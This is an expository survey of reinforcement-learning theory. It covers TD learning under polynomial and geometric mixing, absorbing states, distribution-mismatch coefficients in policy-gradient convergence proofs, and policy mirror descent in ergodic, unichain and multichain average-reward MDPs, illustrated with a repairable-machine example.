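In *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) remove the need to know τ or ω. The step size falls exponentially over the run, from η₀ to η₀/T, and each update shrinks the weights by an amount proportional to 1/√T. This shrinkage, called regularisation, provides a known minimum pull in every direction, so the step size can be chosen without knowing ω. The result needs no projection and applies to the final estimate instead of an average. It also avoids the common practice of discarding most samples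 to make the rest nearly independent, which wastes data and requires knowing τ.

The proof still uses geometric mixing, and the bound still depends on ω. The main error term is of order 1/(ω²T), multiplied by logarithmic factors and by exp(m/log(1/ρ)), which grows exponentially with the mixing time. With m = 1, this exponential factor is about 13,000 at ρ = 0.9 and about 10⁴³ at ρ = 0.99. Li and colleagues suspect that the factor comes from their method of proof, since earlier bounds for algorithms that are given τ grow only linearly with τ.

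*TD(0) Learning converges for Polynomial mixing and non-linear functions* (Sridhar and Johansen, 2025) relaxes the geometric rate, assuming instead that the correlation between samples k steps apart falls as k^(−β) for some β > 1. The weaker assumption matters only for chains with infinitely many states, because a finite chain that converges at all does so geometrically. The chain must still converge to one stationary distribution.

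Their stated error for linear features, of order t^(−β/2), cannot be correct. Independent samples satisfy the assumption for every β, and with γ = 0 and one constant feature, TD estimates an average reward. The typical error of any such estimate from t noisy samples shrinks no faster than 1/√t. The proof treats the sum of the squared step sizes up to time t as decreasing in t, but that sum can only increase.

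The assumption is still usable. If the distance to the stationary distribution, averaged over start states, falls as τ^(−β), the look-back argument requires τ of order α^(−1/β). The error from dependence is then of order α^(1 − 1/β), which vanishes as the step size α shrinks, but more slowly than under geometric mixing.

### When the trajectory enters an absorbing state

For "always fast" at p = 0, "broken" is an absorbing state, meaning that the chain never leaves it, but the chain still mixes geometrically, with m = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Theorems that assume an irreducible chain exclude this case. If a theorem states only the inequality with m and ρ, the condition ω > 0 has to exclude this case. The table shows the constants for "always fast" with one feature per state, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.001. The last column gives the time the first term of the constant-step bound takes to fall by a factor of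 e (about 2.7).

| p | ρ | Look-back τ | ω | Steps to reduce the initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 28 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 59 | 0.091 | 55,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 65 | 0.0099 | 505,000 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 66 | 0 | never |

The mixing time hardly changes between p = 0.01 and p = 0, because the chain quickly reaches "broken" and spends almost all its time there. The eigenvalue ω falls roughly in proportion to p, and learning does slow down. At p = 0.001 the machine works for ten steps on average and is then broken for a thousand, so only about one update in a hundred is for the "working" state.

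At p = 0 those updates stop permanently. The true value of "working" is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. If TD starts from zero with a step size of 0.1 and the machine breaks at the tenth use of "fast", the estimate for "working" is then 0.88. It stays there because every later update changes only the estimate for "broken". Regularisation would continue to change it, but only by pulling it towards zero. A better step size would not solve the problem, since one trajectory contains only one breakage.

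Features that keep ω positive do not help either. With a single feature equal to 1 in both states, ω is 1 for every p. At p = 0, TD converges to a value of 0 for both states, which is correct for "broken" but wrong by 5.26 for "working". The usual guarantees do not cover this error because they weight each state by its long-run share of time. The bounds that avoid ω have the same limitation. If the weighted squared error is ε, the squared error in "working" can be about 101ε at p = 0.001 and arbitrarily large at p = 0.

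A condition on the start state can reveal the problem directly. Wu, Wei and Rinaldo (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for Markov chain induced martingales*, bound the error of averaged TD estimates with high probability, using a spectral gap (another way to express geometric convergence). They require the chain to start only in states with positive stationary probability. The concentration inequality behind their bound depends on the logarithm of a ratio between the start distribution and the stationary one. For a machine that starts out working, this ratio can be as large as 1/d(working), which is 101 at p = 0.001 and about 100,000 at p = 0.000001. The logarithm keeps the ratio's effect small for any positive p, but at p = 0 the ratio is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

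## Distribution-mismatch coefficients in policy-gradient proofs

A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy in the direction that increases its reward fastest. The gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, but an optimal policy may visit states at different frequencies. To prove that the method finds an optimal policy, and not just a point where the gradient is small, theorists bound the ratio between the two policies' visiting frequencies. The largest such ratio across states is the distribution-mismatch coefficient. The start distribution can keep this coefficient finite in discounted problems but not in average-reward problems, where most proofs rely on ergodicity instead.

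### The discounted case

With discounting, the relevant frequency is the discounted visitation distribution of a policy π from a start distribution μ:

d_{π,μ}(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · P(s_t = s).

The advantage of an action, Adv_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), is the change in expected discounted reward from taking a once in s and then returning to π. The performance-difference lemma, due to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, compares two policies through these advantages:

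V_π′(ρ) − V_π(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_{π′,ρ}(s) · Σ_a π′(a | s) · Adv_π(s, a),

where V(ρ) is the expected value when the start state comes from ρ. To see why it holds, follow π′ and add up the discounted advantages of its actions. Each one is, on average, the reward plus γ times V_π at the next state, minus V_π at the current state. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves the total reward of π′ minus V_π at the start.

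The lemma weights each state by how often π′ visits it, so if π′ is an optimal policy π*, the lemma measures the possible improvement in the states that π* visits. But the derivative of V_π(μ) with respect to π(a | s) is d_{π,μ}(s) · Q_π(s, a)/(1 − γ), so the gradient weights each state by how often the current policy π visits it.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues connect the two in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). Let G be the largest first-order improvement available from moving towards any other policy.

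1. By the lemma, the shortfall V*(ρ) − V_π(ρ) is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum over states of d_{π*,ρ}(s) times the largest advantage in s.
2. Replacing d_{π*,ρ}(s) by d_{π,μ}(s) costs at most a factor equal to the largest ratio between them, because the largest advantage in a state is never negative.
3. With the new weights, the expression in step 1 equals G.

The result is

V*(ρ) − V_π(ρ) ≤ max_s [d_{π*,ρ}(s) / d_{π,μ}(s)] · G.

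A small G implies a near-optimal policy only if the ratio is moderate. Optimisation theorists call such an inequality gradient domination. It is useful here because the value is not a concave function of the policy, so a small gradient would not otherwise imply that the policy is close to globally optimal.

### What a start distribution provides

The first term of the sum that defines d_{π,μ}(s) is (1 − γ)μ(s), and the other terms are not negative. So d_{π,μ}(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s) for every policy, and the ratio above is at most D/(1 − γ), where

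D = max_s d_{π*,ρ}(s) / μ(s).

The learner can choose a starting distribution μ for training even if it cares about performance from a different distribution ρ. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that the mismatch coefficient is finite only if μ gives positive probability to every state that has positive probability under the numerator's distribution, and that a uniform μ over S states keeps the coefficient at or below S. If μ and ρ are both the optimal policy's stationary distribution, the coefficient is 1, but the learner would have to know the optimal policy to choose that μ.

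This bound requires the ability to restart anywhere. Kakade and Langford call this requirement a restart distribution and describe it as slightly weaker than a simulator. They contrast it with "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows a single trajectory and cannot reset. They write that a fairly uniform restart distribution "can obviate the need for explicit exploration".

The discounted visitation distribution also satisfies

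d_{π,μ} = (1 − γ) · μ + γ · d_{π,μ} P_π,

so it is the stationary distribution of a process that restarts from μ with probability 1 − γ at each step and otherwise follows π. That process meets the strongest version of Doeblin's condition, with β = 1 − γ and ν = μ, whatever the original MDP looks like. If μ covers all states, the restarting process has no closed set smaller than the whole state space and therefore no trap.

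On the machine with p = 0, suppose half of all runs begin in "working" and half in "broken". With γ = 0.99, every policy, including "always fast", has discounted visitation of at least 0.005 in "working". A gradient method can learn that "fast" is a mistake because each run that starts in "working" has an intact machine, but an operator who owns one machine cannot restart it this way. If every run began in "broken", the visitation of "working" would be 0 and the coefficient would be infinite.

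Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration uses restarts. In each round, it finds a policy π′ that usually picks actions with large advantages, then mixes a share α of π′ into the current policy. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ in the states that the current policy visits after a restart from μ. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) raises the value from μ by at least 𝔸²/(8R). At most 8R²/𝔸² rounds can have an advantage of 𝔸 or more, regardless of the number of states. For R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, this limit is 800 rounds. Mismatch matters only when the algorithm stops, because a small remaining advantage from μ may correspond to a larger shortfall from the start distribution of interest.

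Agarwal and colleagues prove the following bounds on the number of iterations that gradient methods with exact gradients need to reach a shortfall of at most ε. The example uses S = 20, A = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and D = 20.

| Method | Sufficient iterations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 64γ · SA · D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Softmax gradient with a penalty on small probabilities | 320 · S²A² · D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
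| Natural policy gradient | 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) | 2,000 |

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that the visitation frequencies cancel. With a tabular softmax policy, it multiplies the probability of each action in each state by an exponential of that action's advantage, so the update does not shrink in states that the policy almost never visits. In this setting it is the same algorithm as the one by Even-Dar and colleagues that places a learner in every state.

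D is absent only when the advantages are exact. When the learner fits them with a limited set of features, Agarwal and colleagues' general bound contains D times the approximation error. An algorithm can give rarely visited states full-sized updates, but its advantage estimates must still be accurate enough to identify the better action there.

### Vanishing gradients on a chain

Kakade and Langford show that gradient estimates can be uninformative without a broad restart distribution. In their example, an agent starts at one end of a chain of n states, and the goal is at the other end. In each state, one action moves the agent towards the goal and two move it back. If it picks actions at random, it takes an expected 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps to reach the goal, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This is close to the true gradient, which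 is tiny, but it doesn't indicate how to change the policy.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradients do not solve the problem. Their example is a chain with H + 2 states, four actions, a reward only at the far end, and γ = H/(H + 1). If a policy gives every action positive probability but chooses the useful action with probability below 1/4 in each state, the norm of its gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 600, this bound is below 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. Higher derivatives, up to an order that grows almost in proportion to H, are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either.

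These policies visit every state, but they reach the far end of the chain so rarely that the ratio in the gradient-domination inequality grows exponentially with H. This difficulty comes from the policy-gradient method. As Agarwal and colleagues note, E3 and R-MAX learn the same chain in a polynomial number of steps because they plan routes to unexplored states.

### A small coefficient does not guarantee speed

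In practice, most policies use the softmax form, in which π(a | s) is proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}) for a table of parameters θ. The derivative with respect to θ_{s,a} is

d_{π,μ}(s) · π(a | s) · Adv_π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Because of the extra factor π(a | s), the gradient can vanish even in a frequently visited state if the policy has nearly stopped using the better action. Agarwal and colleagues prove that plain softmax gradient ascent still converges to an optimal policy when μ covers all states, but they give no rate and conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow.

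Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirm this. They allow the method every advantage: exact gradients, a uniform start distribution and a uniform initial policy. D is then at most S. Even so, for every γ between 0.96 and 1 and every large enough S, there is an MDP with at most three actions per state on which the method needs at least

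(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

iterations to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here η is the step size, which must be below (1 − γ)²/5, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants.

The MDP contains a chain of about 1/(1 − γ) key states. While earlier states still have poor policies, the gradient in a later state favours the wrong action and drives the probability of the right one towards zero. By the time the earlier states improve, that probability is so low that it takes a long time to recover. The number of iterations each key state needs is at least of the order of the 1.5th power of the number needed two states earlier. Ignoring constants, if the second key state took 1,000 iterations, the twelfth would take more than 10²².

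If the mismatch coefficient is bounded, the gradient-domination inequality implies that a small gradient with respect to the action probabilities means the policy is near-optimal. The softmax parameterization can still create flat regions, where the gradient with respect to the parameters is small but the policy is far from optimal. Natural policy gradient and the penalty in the table's second row both avoid these regions.

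### The performance-difference lemma for average reward

*On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient* (Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues, 2024) explains why letting γ approach 1 in discounted results does not yield average-reward results. The best discounted bound it cites for projected gradient ascent has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵. Converting total reward to reward per step reduces this to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10⁸ at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

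The lemma itself carries over, and its proof is short. For a policy π in an ergodic MDP, let h_π be the bias and

q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) − g_π + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h_π(s′),

the action value relative to the gain. Averaging q_π(s, a) over the actions of π gives h_π(s), by the Bellman equation. Averaging it over the actions of another policy π′ gives

r_π′(s) − g_π + Σ P_π′(s, s′) · h_π(s′).

Now subtract h_π(s) and average over states with the weights d_π′(s). The rewards average to g_π′. The two terms with h_π cancel, because one step of π′ leaves its own stationary distribution unchanged. What remains is the identity that Even-Dar and colleagues' design rests on:

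g_π′ − g_π = Σ_s d_π′(s) · Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] · q_π(s, a).

The proof assumes that the gain g_π is the same from every starting state. If π has several recurrent classes with different gains, the lemma needs another term to account for the chance of ending up in a different class.

The gradient again has the other policy's weights: the derivative of g_π with respect to π(a | s) is d_π(s) · q_π(s, a). The same three steps as before show that the shortfall g* − g_π is at most χ times the largest first-order improvement, where

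χ = max_s d*(s) / d_π(s)

and d* is the stationary distribution of an optimal policy. MDP-OOMD's constant ρ adds up these ratios over states where χ takes the largest.

In the average-reward setting, no choice of start distribution limits the coefficient. *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2023) notes, as a convenience, that the average reward in an ergodic MDP does not depend on the start distribution. Arda and Eryilmaz point out that the same fact removes the discounted proof's main tool, since a policy may spend very little time in a state wherever it starts.

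In Kakade and Langford's second example, this happens during learning. The example has two states, i and j, and a softmax policy that initially spends about 80 per cent of its time in i. Learning in i makes the agent stay there more, so it visits j less often and learns more slowly there. The share of time in j falls from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, while the average reward stays on a plateau.

### Policy mirror descent under ergodicity

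Arda and Eryilmaz bound χ by assuming that every policy induces an irreducible, aperiodic chain. Each stationary probability d_π(s) is then positive. It also varies continuously with π, because d_π is the only solution of a system of linear equations whose coefficients are continuous in π. The set of all policies, including those that never use some action, is closed and bounded, so the smallest value of d_π(s) over all policies and states is a positive number d_min. Therefore χ ≤ 1/d_min for every policy.

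As with the common mixing time, the argument does not determine the number's value. But if the strongest version of Doeblin's condition holds and ν covers every state, d_min is at least β times the smallest ν(s). For example, if β = 0.2 and ν is uniform over 20 states, d_min ≥ 0.01 and χ ≤ 100.

Their algorithm, policy mirror descent, chooses new action probabilities separately in each state. They maximise a step size times the expected q_t under those probabilities, minus a penalty for moving away from the current ones. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the method is natural policy gradient. The weight d_t(s) multiplies both the gradient and the penalty, so it cancels, and the update again does not depend on how often the policy visits a state.

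The mismatch enters when one asks how much an update achieves. The limit of very large steps, in which the new policy takes the best-looking action everywhere, shows this most simply. Let m_t(s) be the largest advantage in state s under the current policy. The lemma gives two relations:

- The gain rises by Σ d_{t+1}(s) · m_t(s), with the weights of the new policy.
- The remaining gap g* − g_t is at most Σ d*(s) · m_t(s), with the weights of the optimal policy.

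If d*(s) is at most χ̄ times d_{t+1}(s) for every state s and update t, each update closes at least a fraction 1/χ̄ of the gap, so after t updates the gap is at most (1 − 1/χ̄)ᵗ times its initial size. With χ̄ = 100, about 690 updates are enough to reduce the gap a thousandfold.

For finite step sizes, the proof adds a term for the distance between the current policy and the optimal one, divided by the step size. This term must shrink at the same rate, so each step size must be at least χ̄/(χ̄ − 1) times the previous one. If χ̄ is unknown, doubling the step size every time gives the same rate with χ̄ replaced by the larger of 2 and χ̄.

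Earlier results gave slower convergence. Arda and Eryilmaz report that Murthy and Srikant proved in 2023 that the gap falls as 1/T for natural policy gradient and similar methods. Kumar and colleagues prove the same rate for projected gradient ascent, also assuming that every policy is irreducible and aperiodic. At that rate, each tenfold reduction in the gap multiplies the total number of iterations by ten, whereas at the geometric rate it adds a fixed number, about 2.3χ̄. The improvement comes from the growing step sizes, since Arda and Eryilmaz's own argument also gives 1/T with a constant step size.

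Kumar and colleagues devote most of their work to proving that the gradient changes smoothly with the policy, which earlier authors had assumed. They remove the arbitrary constant in h by subtracting h's average over states, which gives a formula containing the inverse of I − ΦP_π, where Φ is the matrix that subtracts the average. This inverse would not exist if P_π had two recurrent classes. They describe their result as logarithmic regret, but T is the number of policy updates made with exact gradients, so the result does not conflict with lower bounds of order √T for learning from experience.

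Sun and colleagues had already proved a geometric rate for one form of penalty, but their rate uses the worst mismatch over all policies instead of χ̄. Arda and Eryilmaz need to bound the mismatch only for the policies the algorithm passes through. If step sizes grow faster than geometrically, the eventual rate depends only on the mismatch χ that persists late in the run. If the policies also converge to an optimal one, χ is 1 and the gap shrinks faster than any geometric rate. In simulations on random MDPs, a queue, a grid world and a car-rental problem, the median mismatch fell to between a tenth and a thousandth of its worst value within about 20 to 40 updates.

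The rate with χ̄ is still tight in the worst case. For any χ̄ > 1 and any number of updates T, there is an ergodic MDP on which the gap at each update t up to T stays above half of (1 − 1/χ̄)ᵗ times its initial size, whatever the step sizes. The proof takes a chain that is hard for discounted methods and adds a uniform restart with probability 1/χ̄ per step, which builds the restarting process from the discounted case into the environment. Good behaviour then spreads along the chain by at most one state per update.

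### The cost of estimating the values

When the learner must estimate q_t, errors of size e can leave a gap of up to 2(χ̄ + 1)e. Accuracy ε therefore requires e to be about ε/χ̄, which multiplies the samples per update by χ̄². The algorithm needs about χ̄ updates, so the total contains χ̄³. With a simulator, it is

(S · t_mix³ + S · A · t_mix²) · χ̄³ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors.

The cube of t_mix comes from the trial runs that estimate the bias of each state. Each run has to last about t_mix steps, and its total reward also varies by about t_mix, so reaching error e takes about t_mix²/e² runs, or t_mix³/e² steps. The learner must also subtract the gain at every step, so any error in its estimate of the gain accumulates over the run. If it estimated the gain from all the same rewards, the two sums would cancel exactly and every bias estimate would be 0. Arda and Eryilmaz estimate the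 gain from only the late part of each run. They then sample single steps from each state–action pair to link the actions to the estimated biases, which takes on the order of t_mix² samples per pair instead of t_mix³.

There is a matching lower bound for estimating the values of a single policy, so no method can do this step with fewer samples in the worst case, ignoring logarithms. The bound does not cover the factor χ̄³ or methods that never estimate the values of intermediate policies. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn's planning method needs S · A · t_mix/ε² samples. With S = 20, A = 4, t_mix = 10, χ̄ = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 80,000 samples, compared with about 3 × 10¹² for policy mirror descent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

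A second version of the algorithm learns from one trajectory and represents values with d features. It repeatedly runs the chain for about t_mix steps, so that earlier states have little influence, then records rewards for about as long. The main term in the estimation step's bound, d · t_mix³/e², again matches a lower bound. The full bound also requires that neither the next policy nor the optimal policy use any state–action pair far more often than the current policy does, with this mismatch now measured by a mean square. Keeping every action's probability above a minimum is one way to ensure this, but it slightly reduces the reward the learner can reach.

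### How much "every policy visits every state" excludes

Arda and Eryilmaz call their assumption "a standard regularity condition", but requiring it of every policy assumes limits on what the agent can do. The condition sounds mild to readers used to Markov chains because, for a single chain, it mostly rules out degenerate cases.

Irreducibility under every policy means that no policy lets the agent avoid a state forever. The assumption fails if there is a set containing some but not all of the states, where each state in the set has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside. Once inside, an agent that always picks those actions never visits the other states. Conversely, if under some policy the agent cannot get from one state to another, the states it can reach from the first form such a set.

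In an environment with more than one state, this assumption rules out any action that always leaves the state unchanged. It also excludes every deterministic environment with more than one state, because a deterministic policy there ends in a cycle that either misses some states or makes the chain periodic. Environments in which good behaviour permanently avoids a disaster, as careful work does on the repairable machine, are excluded too. When the assumption holds, even an optimal policy spends at least a share d_min of its time in the worst state.

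Arda and Eryilmaz discuss weakening the assumption to unichain and aperiodic. Part of the argument still holds. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the first policy gives every action positive probability, so do all later policies. No action can leave the recurrent class of such a policy, so the class contains every state that an optimal policy visits in the long run. Each χ_t is therefore finite. States that the optimal policy eventually leaves don't make χ_t infinite, because d*(s) is 0 there. The mixing-time argument also holds, but t_mix now includes the time to reach the recurrent class.

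They lose the bound 1/d_min, since d_min may be 0. They say one must then assume or verify a bound χ̄ on the policies the algorithm passes through. They accurately describe this as changing the constants and not the form of the results, but the constant may have no finite bound in advance.

In the three-room example, which is unichain, suppose the best policy alternates between rooms 1 and 3, while the current policy mostly alternates between rooms 1 and 2 and targets room 3 with probability x. The current policy spends a fraction x/(1 + x) of its time in room 3, and the best policy spends half. The mismatch is (1 + x)/(2x), which is about 500 at x = 0.001 and grows without limit as x approaches 0. At x = 0, the derivative of the gain with respect to every action in room 3 is zero, however good those actions are.

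## Policy gradients when some states are left for good

A policy-gradient proof need not assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. Ganesh and Aggarwal assume only that each policy has a single recurrent class, so some states may be transient and chains may be periodic. The classic policy-gradient theorem already holds in such unichain MDPs, because its proof requires only that the gain be the same from every start state. Controlling the errors of an algorithm that learns from one trajectory was harder.

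### Averages in place of mixing

A periodic chain has no finite mixing time, so Ganesh and Aggarwal use two other constants:

- C_hit is the longest expected time to enter the recurrent class, over all start states and all policies in the class considered. It is essentially Zurek and Chen's transient-time parameter.
- C_tar is the expected time to get from a recurrent state to a target state drawn at random from the stationary distribution, again for the worst policy.

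For a given policy, the expected time to a random target is the same from every recurrent state. For example, "always fast" with p = 0.2 spends two thirds of its time in "working". From "working", the target is "broken" with probability 1/3 and takes 10 steps to reach, so the expected time is 3.3 steps. From "broken", the target is "working" with probability 2/3 and takes 5 steps to reach, so the expected time is also 3.3 steps.

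Let C = C_hit + C_tar. From any start, the average of the state distributions over the first t steps is within C/t of the stationary distribution in total variation distance. The proof splits the run at the moment the chain enters its recurrent class. The chain takes at most C_hit steps on average before that moment, and a known result for irreducible chains, periodic or not, covers the rest. For a chain that alternates between two states, C is 1/2, and the distance is exactly 1/(2t) whenever t is odd. The averages therefore converge, but more slowly than the geometric rate of a mixing chain.

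The algorithm, Natural Actor-Critic with Batching, uses such an average for every update, taken over a batch of B consecutive steps, which reduces both the bias and the mean squared error to order C/B. In each epoch it follows one policy, first to update the critic and then to estimate the natural gradient. With B of order √T and about log T batches for each of these two tasks, a run of a million steps has batches of about 1,000 steps and roughly 36 policy updates, ignoring constants.

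The expected regret against the best policy in the class is of order

√T · (C² · C_tar + C_tar) + T · (√ε_bias + √ε_app),

up to logarithmic factors. The two errors ε_bias and ε_app measure how far the policy class and the critic's features fall short of what the method needs. If either is positive, the bound allows a fixed loss at every step, so the √T rate requires both to be zero or negligible.

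Ganesh and Aggarwal also calculate what existing discounted policy-gradient bounds would give with γ close to 1. Under the best of these bounds, coming within ε of the optimum would take on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, compared with the optimal 1/ε². This approach also requires restarts from a chosen distribution.

### How the proof sets transient states aside

Averaging deals with cycles but not with transient states. Some changes to the critic's weights shift the estimated values of all recurrent states equally, whatever they do to the estimates for transient states. The long-run average update neither amplifies nor reverses these changes, so we call their directions neutral. In an ergodic MDP, the neutral directions are the same for every policy, so one can choose features that exclude them. In a unichain MDP, they depend on which states are transient. For example, under "always careful"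 with one feature per state, "working" is the only recurrent state, so every direction is neutral. A sample from "broken" can still move the weights in one of these directions, and later updates do not, on average, reverse the change.

The proof avoids this problem by showing that the chain soon leaves its transient states. From any state, it enters the recurrent class within 2·C_hit steps with probability at least one half. The probability that it has not done so after B steps is therefore at most

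2^(−⌊B/(2·C_hit)⌋).

Once the chain is in the recurrent class, its future depends only on its current state, so the rest of the analysis can treat it as a chain with no transient states. If C_hit = 10 and B = 1,000, the probability of a late entry is below 10⁻¹⁵. If C_hit = 100 and B is still 1,000, the bound is only 1/32 per epoch, which is too weak to be useful. With a run of 10⁸ steps and B = 10,000, the bound is again below 10⁻¹⁵.

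Ganesh and Aggarwal write that transient states "do not contribute meaningful long-term information". This is true of the gain of a unichain MDP but not of total reward, as the example of the irreplaceable instrument shows.

Two further conditions limit what the relaxation covers. The first requires every change to the policy's parameters to noticeably affect its action probabilities in states it visits in the long run. If each state has its own parameters, any transient state with a choice of actions violates this condition. The second requires the average critic update to correct errors outside the neutral directions with a strength that stays above one positive bound for all policies. On the repairable machine with one feature per state, this strength is 0.2xp/(0.1x + p), where x is the probability of "fast", so it falls to zero as the policy approaches "always careful". A softmax table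 that can come arbitrarily close to that policy meets neither condition. Both are easier to meet when states share parameters or when the transient states offer no choice, as in a fixed commissioning phase.

### The gradient when gains differ

In a multichain MDP, what happens in a transient state can determine which recurrent class the agent ends up in, and therefore its gain. Lee and Ryu proved the first policy-gradient theorem that takes this into account. It covers policies that give every action a positive probability, which they call positive policies.

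Let the start state come from a distribution μ that covers all states, and let g_π(μ) be the resulting expected gain. The theorem uses three quantities besides the action value q_π(s, a):

- d(s) is the long-run share of time that π spends in s when it starts from μ.
- δ(s) is the expected number of visits to s, for a transient state s.
- K_π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · g_π(s′) is the expected gain from the state that action a leads to.

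The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is then

∇g_π(μ) = Σ_{s recurrent} d(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · q_π(s, a)
 + Σ_{s transient} δ(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · K_π(s, a).

The first sum is the familiar gradient, which concerns rewards within a recurrent class. The second concerns which class the agent enters. It contains no immediate rewards because rewards in transient states do not affect the gain.

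Both sums come from a performance-difference lemma for two positive policies, π and π′. Suppose the agent follows π, and at each step we note g_π′ at the current state, which is the gain it would have if it switched to π′ for good. Under π′ itself, this number would stay the same on average. Under π, each visit to a transient state s changes it on average by

Σ_a [π(a | s) − π′(a | s)] · K_π′(s, a).

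Summing these changes over the expected visits gives the effect of π on where the agent ends up. Inside a recurrent class, g_π′ is constant, so the average-reward lemma for ergodic chains gives the remaining difference. As π approaches π′, the lemma yields the gradient formula.

In a unichain MDP, every state has the same gain c, so K_π(s, a) = c for every action. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and

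Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · c = 0.

The second sum is then zero. Lee and Ryu show that it is also zero for positive policies in weakly communicating MDPs, because each such policy has a single recurrent class and therefore a constant gain.

The second sum matters, for example, when an operator in an office must choose permanently between two workshops, one earning 0.8 per step and the other 0.5. Each attempt to enter a workshop succeeds with probability 0.1, and the operator keeps trying until one succeeds. If the operator tries the better workshop with probability x on each attempt, the gain from the office is 0.8x + 0.5(1 − x), so its derivative with respect to x is 0.3. The office has a stationary probability of 0, so the first sum contributes nothing there. In the second sum, the operator is in the office for 10 steps on average, and trying the better workshop instead of the other raises the expected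 gain by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. The product is 0.3, which matches the derivative, so a learner needs the second sum to make this irreversible choice.

### Why every action needs a positive probability

Whether one state can reach another depends only on which transitions are possible, and these are the same under all positive policies. All positive policies therefore have the same transient states and recurrent classes. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, had already used this fact for undiscounted total reward, a setting they connect with the training of large language models. Since a positive policy takes every action with positive probability, each of its recurrent classes is a closed set.

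The gain changes continuously with the policy as long as the recurrent classes and the set of transient states stay the same. When an action's probability reaches zero, a recurrent class can split or a transient state can become recurrent, and the gain can jump.

The mathematics of this jump is much older than policy-gradient theory. In *Perturbation Theory and Finite Markov Chains* (1968), Schweitzer studied how a chain's stationary distribution responds to small changes in its transition probabilities. When the chain has several recurrent classes, a formula for this response exists if and only if the change neither alters the number of classes nor mixes them. In *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv give Schweitzer's example of a two-state chain that switches state with probability ε/2 at each step. For every positive ε, the chain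 spends half its time in each state in the long run. At ε = 0, it stays forever in the state where it started. The transition matrix changes smoothly as ε goes to 0, but the matrix of long-run probabilities jumps from rank 1 to rank 2.

Changes from one positive policy to another always meet Schweitzer's condition, so Lee and Ryu can differentiate the gain on the set of positive policies. The best gain that positive policies can approach may be lower than the best gain over all policies. Lee and Ryu therefore call a policy ε-optimal "with respect to positive policies" if its gain is within ε of the best that positive policies can approach.

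### Clipped mirror ascent

α-clipped policy mirror ascent uses the same kind of update as policy mirror descent but keeps every action's probability at or above a chosen α > 0. It scores an action by q_π(s, a) in a recurrent state and by K_π(s, a) in a transient state.

Clipping keeps the mismatch between policies finite. Let C_α be the largest ratio between the weights that any two clipped policies give the same state, where the weight is δ(s) for transient states and d(s) for recurrent ones. For transient states, δ(s) is at least μ(s), so the start distribution helps bound the ratio, as it does under discounting. For recurrent states, the bound depends on α, because a positive policy may visit a state arbitrarily rarely.

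With exact scores, every update keeps or improves the gain. After k updates with a constant step size η, the gap to the best clipped policy is at most

(D₀/η + C_α · Δ₀)/(k + 1),

where Δ₀ is the initial gap and D₀ the initial weighted distance from the best clipped policy. If the step sizes grow fast enough, the method reaches Arda and Eryilmaz's geometric rate for ergodic MDPs, with C_α in place of their mismatch bound.

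When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm needs a simulator to estimate the scores and identify transient states. To classify a state, it runs the policy from that state long enough to enter a recurrent class, and then long enough to visit every state in that class. If the second part of the run never visits the original state, that state is almost certainly transient.

With growing step sizes, the bound on the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best clipped policy is of order 1/ε⁶. Estimating a gain to accuracy e takes about 1/e² runs of about 1/e steps each, or about 1/e³ steps in total. Estimating q_π then requires subtracting the estimated gain at each of about 1/ε steps. The errors in the gain add up over these steps, so each must be of order ε², which takes about (1/ε²)³ = 1/ε⁶ steps.

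With a constant step size, Lee and Ryu give a total of 1/ε¹², because errors also add up over about 1/ε updates. Neither total includes the number of updates, which contributes a further factor of about 1/ε in the constant case and C_α in the other. Arda and Eryilmaz contrast the 1/ε⁶ with their own 1/ε² in the ergodic case. At ε = 0.1, these factors are a million and a hundred. They also note that the multichain result targets the best clipped policy, "not the optimum".

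### The machine that nobody can repair

That difference is as large as it can be on the machine with p = 0 and q = 0. A policy that uses "fast" with probability x > 0 breaks the machine after 10/x steps on average and then earns nothing, so its gain is 0. At x = 0, the gain from "working" is 0.8. In Schweitzer's terms, raising x from 0 to any positive value reduces the number of recurrent classes from two to one.

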